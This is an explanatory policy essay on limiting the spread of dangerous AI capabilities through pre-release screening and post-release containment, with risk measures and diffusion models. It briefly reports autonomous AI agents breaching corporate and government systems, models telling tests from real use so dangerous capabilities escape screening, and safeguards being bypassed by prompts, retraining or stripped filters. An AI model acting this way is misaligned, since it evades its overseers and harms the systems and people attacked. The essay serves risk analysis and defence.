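# Combining pre-release screening with post-release containment to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

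## What screening and containment are, and where each acts

A dangerous capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, that could cause very large harm. The usual examples are carrying out a major cyberattack and making a biological weapon. Developers seldom build these capabilities on purpose. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make a model valuable also seem to make it dangerous in the wrong hands.

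Developers and governments can limit the danger both before and after a model is released. Screening means testing a model before release and then deciding whether to release, alter, restrict or withhold it. Containment means everything people do after release to limit who can use a dangerous capability, how far it spreads and how much harm its use causes. (AI researchers also use "containment" for locking a model inside a test environment, but that is not the meaning here.) The common advice is to do both, because containment should catch some of what screening misses. It is less clear how much containment adds, since the two may reinforce each other or may stop mostly the same harms. The central question is when both together reduce harm by more than the sum of their separate effects.

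In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Pazzanese interviewed the computer scientist Stephen Casper, a co-author of the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. That paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. Casper's group counts a terrorist incident as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds close to those in some laws on advanced AI. Casper expects the first such incident to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded closed one. Preventing an incident with an open-weight model depends largely on screening, because so little can be done after release, whereas a closed model leaves more room for containment.

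### From training to damage

Computer security specialists have long described an attack as a chain of steps, as in Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a similar "Misuse Chain" for AI. An actor first acquires the capabilities that a harmful act requires, some of them from AI and some not. The actor then commits the act, harm follows, and other people respond. Someone can intervene at each point by changing which capabilities exist and who holds them, by reducing the harm, or by punishing the culprit and changing the rules. The Misuse Chain starts with the actor, and adding the model's history before that point gives a longer chain: training, internal use, release, acquisition, attempt and damage.

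The ability to find flaws in software is one example of a dangerous capability. A model that learns to read and repair code during training also learns to spot errors that an intruder could use to break in. Screening happens before release, while only the developer's staff run the model. Testers measure what it can do, and managers decide how to respond.

The AI company Anthropic faced this decision in 2026 with Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding software flaws. Anthropic at first kept it from the public. From April it gave a preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*. The US government was among the organisations with access, and the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) attributes the limits to the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities.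 In June Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with guardrails against its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). Mythos itself stayed restricted. Over a few months, Anthropic used most of the options that screening offers on more or less one capability.

Suppose that a criminal group wants that capability. It might open an account under a false name and use prompts to get past a hosted model's safeguards. It might also download an open-weight model of similar skill, steal the parameters of a closed one, or wait for a less careful developer to release an equivalent. Containment starts at this stage, called acquisition. The developer checks who its customers are, watches for suspicious patterns of requests and closes accounts.

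After acquiring the capability, the group still needs a target, machines to attack from and some way to profit. In biology and chemistry even more work remains, since someone must make and spread a toxin before it harms anyone. Containment can therefore also act on parts of the plan that don't involve AI, for example when a supplier refuses an order for a dangerous ingredient. If the attempt goes ahead, defenders can only limit the damage, by repairing the flaw before the attackers reach the next victim or by cutting infected machines off from the rest of a network.

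Some harm can occur without a criminal group. Pazzanese reports that rogue agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. A model could attempt such a breach itself while still in internal use, before anyone has decided whether to release it.

Withholding a model does not fully prevent its spread either, because thieves may take the parameters. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues observe that a stolen model is as risky as an open-weight release and may have none of the mitigations that a responsible developer would have added. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

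### The forms of release

How much containment is possible depends on what the developer lets outsiders access. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose parameters, data and code are all free to use. Four forms of access are enough to trace how a dangerous capability spreads.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do afterwards |
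|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's own staff | It can retrain the model, lock it away or delete it. |
| Selected users | People or organisations the developer has approved | It can watch a short list of known users and end the access of any of them, so long as the model stays on its servers. |
| Hosted access | Anyone with an account, through the developer's servers | It can monitor and limit use, improve the safeguards, close accounts and switch the model off. |
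| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the numerical parameters | It can publish warnings and better versions, but it cannot watch, change or recall a copy that someone has downloaded. |

The important difference is between the last two rows. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do about misuse, from spotting and investigating unusual activity to withdrawing the model, and notes that the host can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, shrink it so that it costs less to run, and pass it on, without the developer's knowledge. Removing safety mechanisms sometimes takes almost no skill. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few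 lines of code.

Hosting a model doesn't guarantee control over it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some hosts let customers retrain a model through the developer's own service, which can override the model's guardrails. Making a model downloadable also doesn't give everyone immediate use of its capabilities. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends running its model Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for large models. People without such equipment can download the model but are still far from being able to use it, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

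The need for equipment may slow the spread less than it seems, because only one capable group has to remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks to organisations with resources like a developer's own. Once a professional team has republished a model without its safeguards, ordinary users can download it and run it directly.

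A single model often passes through several of these forms. Z.AI, another Chinese developer and a co-author of the framework by Tse and colleagues, gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after offering hosted access. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it in 2019, while Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 the day it announced the model. A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights can learn from how people use it while it can still restrict access.

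### Where the borders blur

Screening is distinct from the safeguards it may lead to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, separates the two. Tests for dangerous capabilities show whether a model needs safeguards. Red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would, then shows whether they are good enough. A test protects people only through the decisions it changes. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards.

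Those safeguards are hard to classify. A developer builds a filter before release, perhaps because of a test result, but the filter acts after release, each time it blocks a request. It makes sense to count the decision to add the filter as screening and the blocking as containment. Otherwise, an analyst adding up the two effects could count the same blocked request twice. Protecting the parameters of a withheld model is also hard to classify. The model has not been released, but without that protection a thief could undo the decision to withhold it.

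Containment also overlaps with resilience, which the *International AI Safety Report* defines as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Resilience helps against many dangers, whether or not AI contributed to them. For example, a bank that asks its customers for a second proof of identity is safer from every kind of intruder. Containment responds to a particular capability already in circulation, as when software companies hurry to repair flaws that a new model has exposed. Some sources draw the line differently. Shah and colleagues put the rapid repair of software under "societal readiness", and the *International AI Safety Report* treats the checking of orders for synthetic DNA as resilience, although such a check could also count as containment when it stops a would-be attacker at the attempt stage.

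The first edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, covered assessing risk, developing safe systems and controlling them after deployment. In the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough.

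### Why the combination is hard to judge

When a screening test misses a dangerous capability, the result looks the same as one for a harmless model, and the developer may not learn of the mistake until someone misuses the capability. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which the *International AI Safety Report* gives as a reason why dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

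Containment has more evidence to work with than screening, since a host can see what people are asking for and the police can see what they have done, but by then the useful part of the capability may already be outside the host's control. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who in 2021 reversed a setting in MegaSyn, a drug discovery program, so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. If MegaSyn had been a hosted service, its owner could have closed the researchers' account the next morning, but that would not have erased the list.

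Open weights make both weaknesses worse. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. Websites that distribute models can take a dangerous one down, which deters many casual users, but a determined user can look for a copy saved or posted elsewhere. If screening misses a dangerous capability, the developer therefore has no way to withdraw it, even after discovering it.

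Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. They argue that restrictions on a capability tend to be blunter than later measures, because the person who imposes them knows less about what any given user intends. They advise restricting capabilities where later measures are not enough, where the harm would be very large, or where a restriction can target misuse and leave most other use alone. Their example of the first case is nuclear weapons, which are so difficult to defend against that governments try to stop others from getting them.

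On that view, screening is mainly a substitute for containment, useful when containment is weak, and having both would often add little. But Anderljung and Hazell also describe early measures that make later ones work. For example, a developer can build an invisible mark into the images a model produces. The mark prevents nothing, and neither it nor a social media platform's detector is much use alone. Together they let the platform recognise a fake, and the mark can help investigators trace the fake.

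## How worst-case harm is measured

Risk analysts use several measures of worst-case harm, and whether screening or containment appears to do more good can depend on the measure. All of them treat the harm from releasing a model as an uncertain loss, $L$, with some possible values far more likely than others.

Analysts must first decide which harm to count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common risk thresholds across AI companies, separates the harm that would happen without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible. Only the additional harm bears on a release decision. It can even be negative, as *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out. (Developers also speak of worst-case testing, in which they retrain a model to be as dangerous as they can make it, but that measures capability and not harm.)

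### Five measures

The largest possible loss is the smallest amount that the loss is certain not to exceed:

$$L_{\max} = \inf\{x : P(L > x) = 0\}$$

It takes no account of probability. For a biological weapon it might be most of humanity, both before and after almost any precaution.

A second measure is the probability that the loss exceeds a catastrophe threshold $c$, written $P(L > c)$. Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use much the same threshold as Casper's group: more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Under this measure, an attack that injures 51 people counts the same as one that kills a million.

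The quantile, which financiers call value at risk (VaR), is the loss that outcomes stay within with a chosen probability $p$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(L) = \inf\{x : P(L \le x) \ge p\}$$

With $p$ at 0.99, the loss is no larger than this in at least 99 cases out of 100. The quantile gives no information about how bad the remaining cases are. Expected shortfall (ES) fills that gap by averaging all the quantiles beyond $p$, which gives the average loss in the worst 1 percent of outcomes:

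$$\mathrm{ES}_p(L) = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

It leaves out everything milder, so a policy that prevents many medium-sized harms may earn no credit. Expected harm includes every outcome, multiplying each loss $l_i$ by its probability $p_i$:

$$E(L) = \sum_i p_i\, l_i$$

It makes no distinction between a certain loss of 10 and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000.

### One risk, several answers

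Suppose a release has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and otherwise does no harm. Screening that catches 60 percent of dangerous cases (its sensitivity) lowers the chance to 0.8 percent. Containment leaves the chance at 2 percent but halves the loss to 500.

| Measure | Neither | Screening alone | Containment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Chance of a loss above 400 | 2% | 0.8% | 2% |
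| Chance of a loss above 600 | 2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 99 percent quantile | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 percent | 1,000 | 800 | 500 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 8 | 10 |

Screening looks better by expected harm, the quantile and the lower threshold, while containment looks better by the other three measures. The quantile falls to 0 after screening because it excludes the worst 1 percent of cases, and the remaining chance of harm is only 0.8 percent. Expected shortfall still includes that chance. For an event that either happens or does not, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate expected shortfall by multiplying the loss by $p/(1-\tau)$ or 1, whichever is smaller. Here $p$ is the event's probability and $1-\tau$ is the share of worst outcomes. After screening, the multiplier is 0.8.

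The ranking also depends on how far into the tail an analyst looks. At the 99.5 percent quantile, the loss is 1,000 with screening and 500 with containment, so containment now ranks higher. Expected shortfall over the worst 5 percent of outcomes is 160 with screening and 200 with containment, which favours screening. Over the worst 1.6 percent, expected shortfall is the same for both.

AI researchers have not settled on one measure of worst-case harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI systems, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends basing misuse limits on expected harm. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms from language models, mainly uses the average harm over the worst 5 percent of prompts. This average is easier to estimate than the tail of catastrophic harm, because testers can run as many prompts as their budget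 allows.

Adding quantiles can also understate the combined risk. For example, two developers might each release a screened model with an independent 0.8 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Each would report a 99 percent quantile of 0, and a regulator who added the two would find no risk. But the chance that at least one model causes the loss is about 1.6 percent, so the quantile for the pair is 1,000. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* observes that, outside the bell-shaped normal distribution and a few other special cases, the quantile of a total can exceed the sum of the quantiles of its parts. Adding expected shortfalls never understates the combined expected shortfall, which in this example is 800 for each model and about 1,006 for the pair.

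Even expected shortfall must be defined carefully when the loss distribution has jumps. *R-BED* and *SHARP* both define it as the average of all losses at or above the quantile. For the screened model, the quantile is 0 and no loss is below 0, so that formula averages every outcome and gives 8 instead of 800. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* shows that averages of this kind can fail for such distributions. The integral above avoids the problem.

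### When the average has no value

The example has only two outcomes, whereas real disasters vary enormously in size, and a few of the largest can account for most of the harm. Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law. In the simplest kind, the Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a loss $x$ is

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad x \ge \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest loss and $\alpha$, the tail index, sets how quickly larger losses become rare. When $\alpha$ is 1, exceeding a loss ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. Losses between 1 million and 10 million then add as much to the average as losses between 10 million and 100 million, and so on without end, so the average is infinite. When $\alpha$ is below 1, each larger range adds more than the one before.

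Several kinds of disaster have estimated tail indices below 1, which imply an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics. Any actual record of losses has a finite average, but under such a model the average keeps rising as the record grows, because occasionally a new loss is far larger than all the earlier ones. Expected shortfall can also be infinite. The quantile is always finite, which is its main advantage here.

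Real losses are always finite, since there are only so many people and so much money. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that infinite-mean models still fit the data better in many cases. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes how an analyst can force a finite average by cutting off the distribution at some level or thinning its tail. With a cut-off, the average depends heavily on the level chosen. If the smallest loss is 1 and the tail index is 0.65, counting every loss above a million as a million gives an average of about 360, and raising the limit to a billion gives about 4,000.

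Heavy tails can also reverse the comparison between screening and containment. If the chance of a harmful event is still 2 percent but the loss follows the Pareto distribution just described, the 99.9 percent quantile starts at about 100. Screening that prevents 60 percent of events lowers it to about 24, while containment that halves every loss lowers it only to 50. With the fixed loss of 1,000, containment did better at this quantile. Expected harm remains infinite under either measure. Containment could make it finite by capping the loss, for example by stopping an attack from spreading past a certain number of machines. Imperfect screening could not, because the events it missed would be as large as before.

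### From scenarios to a loss distribution

There is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely extreme losses are. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a loss distribution from invented scenarios. The idea comes from terrorism insurance in the United States, where the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the scenario specifies the amounts of explosive and caesium, the time of day and the wind direction, so an insurer can work out which of the buildings and workers it covers would be in the affected area.

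An agency would write equally specific stories about AI. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a laboratory at a school or company, and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars during the morning rush. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story then estimate how often such an event would occur, $\lambda$, and how much it would cost on average, $\xi$. The agency combines their figures with estimates from real events, publishes the result and writes another scenario. The total catastrophic loss over a period $t$ is

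$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of events and $Z_i$ the loss from each. Each scenario adds $\lambda\xi$ to the expected loss per year. For instance, an event that happens once in 200 years and costs 10 billion dollars on average adds 50 million dollars a year, which an analyst who looked only at past events would leave out.

Separating writers from underwriters also guards against exaggeration, since an underwriter can give a frightening story a tiny probability. The method has serious limits, most of which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. The estimates are not checked against real events, and the total omits scenarios nobody has imagined. The model treats events as independent, although one newly discovered software flaw could set off a series of attacks. It also assumes that the average loss is finite, which is doubtful given the tail indices for cyber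 incidents.

*R-BED* is more cautious. When analysts have no defensible loss distribution, they report the loss under a severe but plausible scenario, list their assumptions and give no tail figure. For capabilities that few people have yet misused, this is easier to defend than a precise expected shortfall.

### Harms without an exchange rate

The measures so far all require a single number for the loss, but there is no agreed way to convert deaths, stolen records and money into a common unit. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this problem by setting separate thresholds for casualties and damage, and a risk that meets either one is catastrophic.

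Nagaraj and Lee develop this approach for AI agents. Their main example is a customer service agent that might lose money, expose data or break rules. Instead of computing one risk figure, they look for every combination of safeguards that keeps each kind of harm within its own limit:

$$\rho(X) = \{m \in \mathcal{M} : X(m) \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

Here $X$ is the list of harms, $m$ is a combination of safeguards from the available options $\mathcal{M}$, $X(m)$ is the harm that remains, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains the results that the organisation will accept. The answer is a set of combinations, which is why mathematicians call the measure set-valued. (Nagaraj and Lee use "containment" for all safeguards, including those that a developer builds in before release.)

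Human review makes harm less frequent by blocking some harmful actions. Reversibility, such as the ability to cancel a payment, reduces the loss from actions that can be undone. Prevention makes a whole class of action impossible, for instance by never giving the agent permission to make irrevocable transfers. Extra reversibility cannot make up for missing prevention, because nobody can cancel an irrevocable transfer.

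Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a test that a designer can apply in advance. Suppose each irreversible event costs at least 50,000 dollars and has a probability of about 0.59 percent. By the rule for yes-or-no events, expected shortfall over the worst 1 percent is then at least 29,700 dollars. If the organisation's limit is 2,500 dollars, no amount of review or reversibility can bring expected shortfall within it. The proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action, so part of the conclusion follows from that assumption. In a separate simulation, however, reviewers could block 90 percent of the harmful actions they examined. As review and reversibility increased, the 99 percent quantile fell below the limit but expected shortfall never did. Nagaraj and Lee chose all these figures for illustration, so the results show how safeguards can fail to replace one another, but not how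 often that happens.

A limit on probability also needs a unit. Nagaraj and Lee consider a limit of one irreversible catastrophe per 1,000 customer sessions. A service with a million sessions a year could meet that limit and still have 1,000 catastrophes a year.

### How small a chance of global catastrophe is acceptable

The hardest limit to set is for an event that could kill everyone. The physicist Adrian Kent took up the question after a dispute about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States. Some people feared the collider might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would consume the Earth in a runaway reaction. One group of physicists argued from the observed rate of supernovae that the chance of this happening over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this bound safe.

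Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The same calculation with a second group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000. Kent argued that expected deaths understate the harm, because people generally prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average, and society loses at least as much from 120 deaths together as from 120 separate ones. The gamble is therefore at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, and no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Keeping expected deaths below one requires a probability of catastrophe below about 1.6 in 10 billion.

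Kent derived a much lower figure by comparison with radiation policy. British guidelines for nuclear waste called for reducing the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people to below 1 in a million per year. Scaling that up from about five deaths to 6 billion gives a limit of roughly $10^{-15}$ per year. Kent also considered future generations: if 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, with lifespans of 100 years, extinction would mean the loss of $10^{17}$ lives, and the limit would fall to about $10^{-22}$ per year.

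These limits apply to what a safety argument can guarantee. Kent stressed that the true risk from the collider might well be zero, as established theory suggested. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel at the European laboratory CERN, still called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

One objection is that Kent counted harms but not benefits. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that government agencies may accept considerably higher risks when they think the benefits outweigh them. Kent replied that the judgement about 120 certain deaths already reflects the collider's benefits, but conceded that $10^{-15}$ might be too strict once they were counted. Critics also said that such limits would stop much of science. Kent answered that further research could often lower a bound before an experiment began. Kent also responded to the complaint that people value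 more than survival, saying that few other values have such wide support.

Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 1 in a billion per year. Kent rejected this because an existing natural risk does not justify adding an artificial one. If an industry killed 10,000 bystanders a year, those deaths would not be acceptable just because far more people die of natural causes.

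The comparison with 120 certain deaths is the most persuasive part of the argument because it does not depend on a view about future generations or a borrowed radiation rule. The stricter limits are far below anything that testing alone could establish. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly would have accepted a chance of up to 3 in a million that the first tests would destroy life on Earth. Reducing that risk to $10^{-15}$ means dividing it by 3 billion. A screen with 60 percent sensitivity divides the risk by 2.5, so this reduction would take about 24 such screens in a row, all independent of each other.

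## How a dangerous capability spreads once it is out

A dangerous capability can spread as copies of a model, as the ability to build an equivalent model, or as know-how for using one. Each takes different resources, so a measure that stops people from copying a model may do nothing to stop them from building an equivalent one.

### Copies, equivalents and know-how

Copying a model costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. Running the copy costs more, but that cost is falling. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from no more than a year earlier. Open models can also be cheaper than closed ones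 for the same work. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both always solved. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost per task, at list prices, at $0.28 for DeepSeek's model and $12.50 for Anthropic's.

Even a free model may attract few users. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

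Building an equivalent system takes chips, engineers and data, but the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

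A developer can also save work through distillation, training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Imitation may transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. If the stronger model refuses to write attacks, for instance, its outputs contain few to imitate.

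Published research helps every developer, but the leading companies publish less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Such knowledge now spreads mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

Know-how includes prompts that get past safeguards, ways of connecting a model to hacking tools, and knowledge of where a target is weak. Defenders sometimes spread this know-how themselves. When Mozilla publishes a security fix before sending the update to users of its Firefox browser, attackers can work out from the fix where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had the AI model GLM-5.3 try this, and it produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about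 $1,000 each.

### From doubling to take-off

The simplest model of spread is growth with a constant doubling time. If $N_0$ people hold a capability at the start and their number doubles every $d$ months, the number after $t$ months is

$$N(t) = N_0\, 2^{t/d}$$

Ten holders whose number doubles monthly become 320 after five months and more than 10,000 after ten.

Growth slows once most of the people who want the capability have it. The logistic curve, or S-curve of adoption, adds a ceiling $K$ and reduces the growth rate in proportion to the share of potential users who already hold the capability:

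$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{N_0} - 1\right) 2^{-t/d}}$$

The number of holders roughly doubles each month at first, grows fastest at half the ceiling, and then levels off. With a ceiling of 10,000, ten holders grow to 5,000 in about ten months. Starting with five holders instead of ten would delay the whole curve by only a month, since five holders double once to reach ten.

Both formulas treat spread as certain. But when only one or two people hold a stolen model, it may not spread at all, because the police may catch them or they may keep it to themselves. A branching process accounts for this chance by modeling each holder separately. Each holder passes the capability to a random number of others, and the average of that number is the reproduction number, $R$.

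Suppose the number of recipients follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent chance events. A chain dies out only if the chains that start from all $n$ recipients die out too, so the probability $q$ of dying out satisfies

$$q = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-R}R^n}{n!}\, q^n = e^{-R(1-q)}$$

The chance that one introduction takes off is $z = 1 - q$, which gives

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$$

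If $R$ is 1 or less, the only solution is $z = 0$ and every chain eventually dies out. It may still do harm first: with $R$ at 0.8, a chain reaches five holders on average, including the one who started it. If $R$ is 1.5, $z$ is about 0.58, so a single leak has a 42 percent chance of fizzling out. With $k$ independent introductions, the chance that at least one takes off is

$$1 - (1 - z)^k$$

With five leaks, the chance of take-off is $1 - 0.42^5$, or about 99 percent. Preventing four of them would lower it only to 58 percent.

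For the same $R$, $z$ can be much lower if a few holders do most of the sharing. Suppose 95 percent of holders pass the model to nobody and 5 percent pass it to 30 people each. $R$ is still 1.5, but $z$ falls to about 0.03, and the chance that at least one of five introductions takes off falls to about 14 percent. Stolen weights may well spread this way, since most thieves have reason to keep the file to themselves but one might post it on a forum.

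The speed of spread depends on both $R$ and the time $g$ each holder takes to pass the capability on. The doubling time for the number of holders is $g \ln 2 / \ln R$. With $R$ at 1.5, that is 12 days if passing the capability on takes a week, and about seven weeks if it takes a month.

### Where the comparison with epidemics holds

A virus usually spreads through contact between people. Publicly posted weights need no such contact, because anyone can download them from the same website on the same day. $R$ could be zero, with no user passing the file to anyone, and the model could still have thousands of holders. A better model for this case has people take up the capability directly from the source. If a share $a$ of the remaining potential users does so each month, then

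$$N(t) = K\left[1 - (1-a)^t\right]$$

The table compares the three curves for a ceiling of 10,000 users. The first two start with ten holders and initially double every month, and in the third, $a$ is 10 percent.

| Months | Constant doubling (no ceiling) | S-curve | Publicly posted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 320 | 310 | 4,100 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 5,060 | 6,500 |
| 15 | 327,680 | 9,700 | 7,900 |

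A dangerous capability may spread slowly at first, while only a few people have it and investigators might still find them. Publicly posting a model's weights removes this early stage, so containment that depends on tracing the first holders can do little after an open release.

$R$ is more useful when a capability has to be passed from person to person, as when a thief shares stolen weights within a small circle. Tricks for getting past a hosted model's safeguards also spread this way. If each user of a trick brings in 0.3 new users a day and keeps an account for five days before the host closes it, $R$ is 1.5. Closing accounts after three days would lower it to 0.9. The host could also repair the safeguard, which would end every chain of transmission at once and has no close parallel in most epidemics.

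### What AI agents pass to one another

Content could spread especially fast among AI agents, because one agent's output is often another's input. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Behind the Prompt*, using posts from Moltbook, a social network where every user is an AI agent configured by a person. They collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the 12 days after the network launched in January 2026. They searched the posts for keywords linked to 47 capabilities: 29 benign (such as programming in Python), 11 with both good and bad uses (such as automated trading) and 7 risky (such as exploiting software flaws). They found that 18,350 agents mentioned at least one.

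Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours, although some of that growth may simply reflect new agents joining a new platform. The estimated $R$ was 1.26 for risky capabilities, 2.33 for benign ones and 3.53 for those with both uses. The estimates come from an epidemic model in which a community can take up a topic, drop it and take it up again. When activity in such a model is steady, each active member produces exactly one new one. If a share $f$ is already active, only the remaining $1 - f$ can be converted, so $R(1-f) = 1$ and

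$$R = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

Zerhoudi and colleagues set $f$ to the share of the 18,350 agents that had mentioned a capability of the given kind by the end of the 12 days. An $R$ of 1.26 corresponds to an $f$ of about 21 percent.

This formula gives a value above 1 as soon as a single agent mentions a topic, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge, so the 1.26 is no evidence that talk of risky capabilities sustains itself. To test whether agents were picking up topics from each other, the researchers shuffled the timestamps of the mentions 1,000 times. The real timing suggested that talk of benign and mixed-use capabilities was spreading between agents, but the timing for risky ones was consistent with chance (p = 0.993).

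Zerhoudi and colleagues also conclude that the spread is hard to suppress, because $R$ stayed above 1 even when they modelled 70 percent less transmission and faster recovery. That conclusion is doubtful because, by their own rule, $R$ falls in proportion to transmission, so a 70 percent cut would lower the risky figure from 1.26 to 0.38. They appear to have reduced $f$ instead, which can never bring $R$ below 1 in their formula.

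The study also measured awareness rather than ability, and an agent that writes about software exploits may be unable to carry one out. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents must be exposed to a capability before they can adopt it, so exposure limits how fast it can spread. That holds for a new technique, but an agent may already have other abilities from the model it runs on.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

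One measure of how fast the ability to build an equivalent spreads is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index on many random resamples of the results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. This test is generous to open models, and requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months.

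*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure, based on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it had grown by a day every day since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

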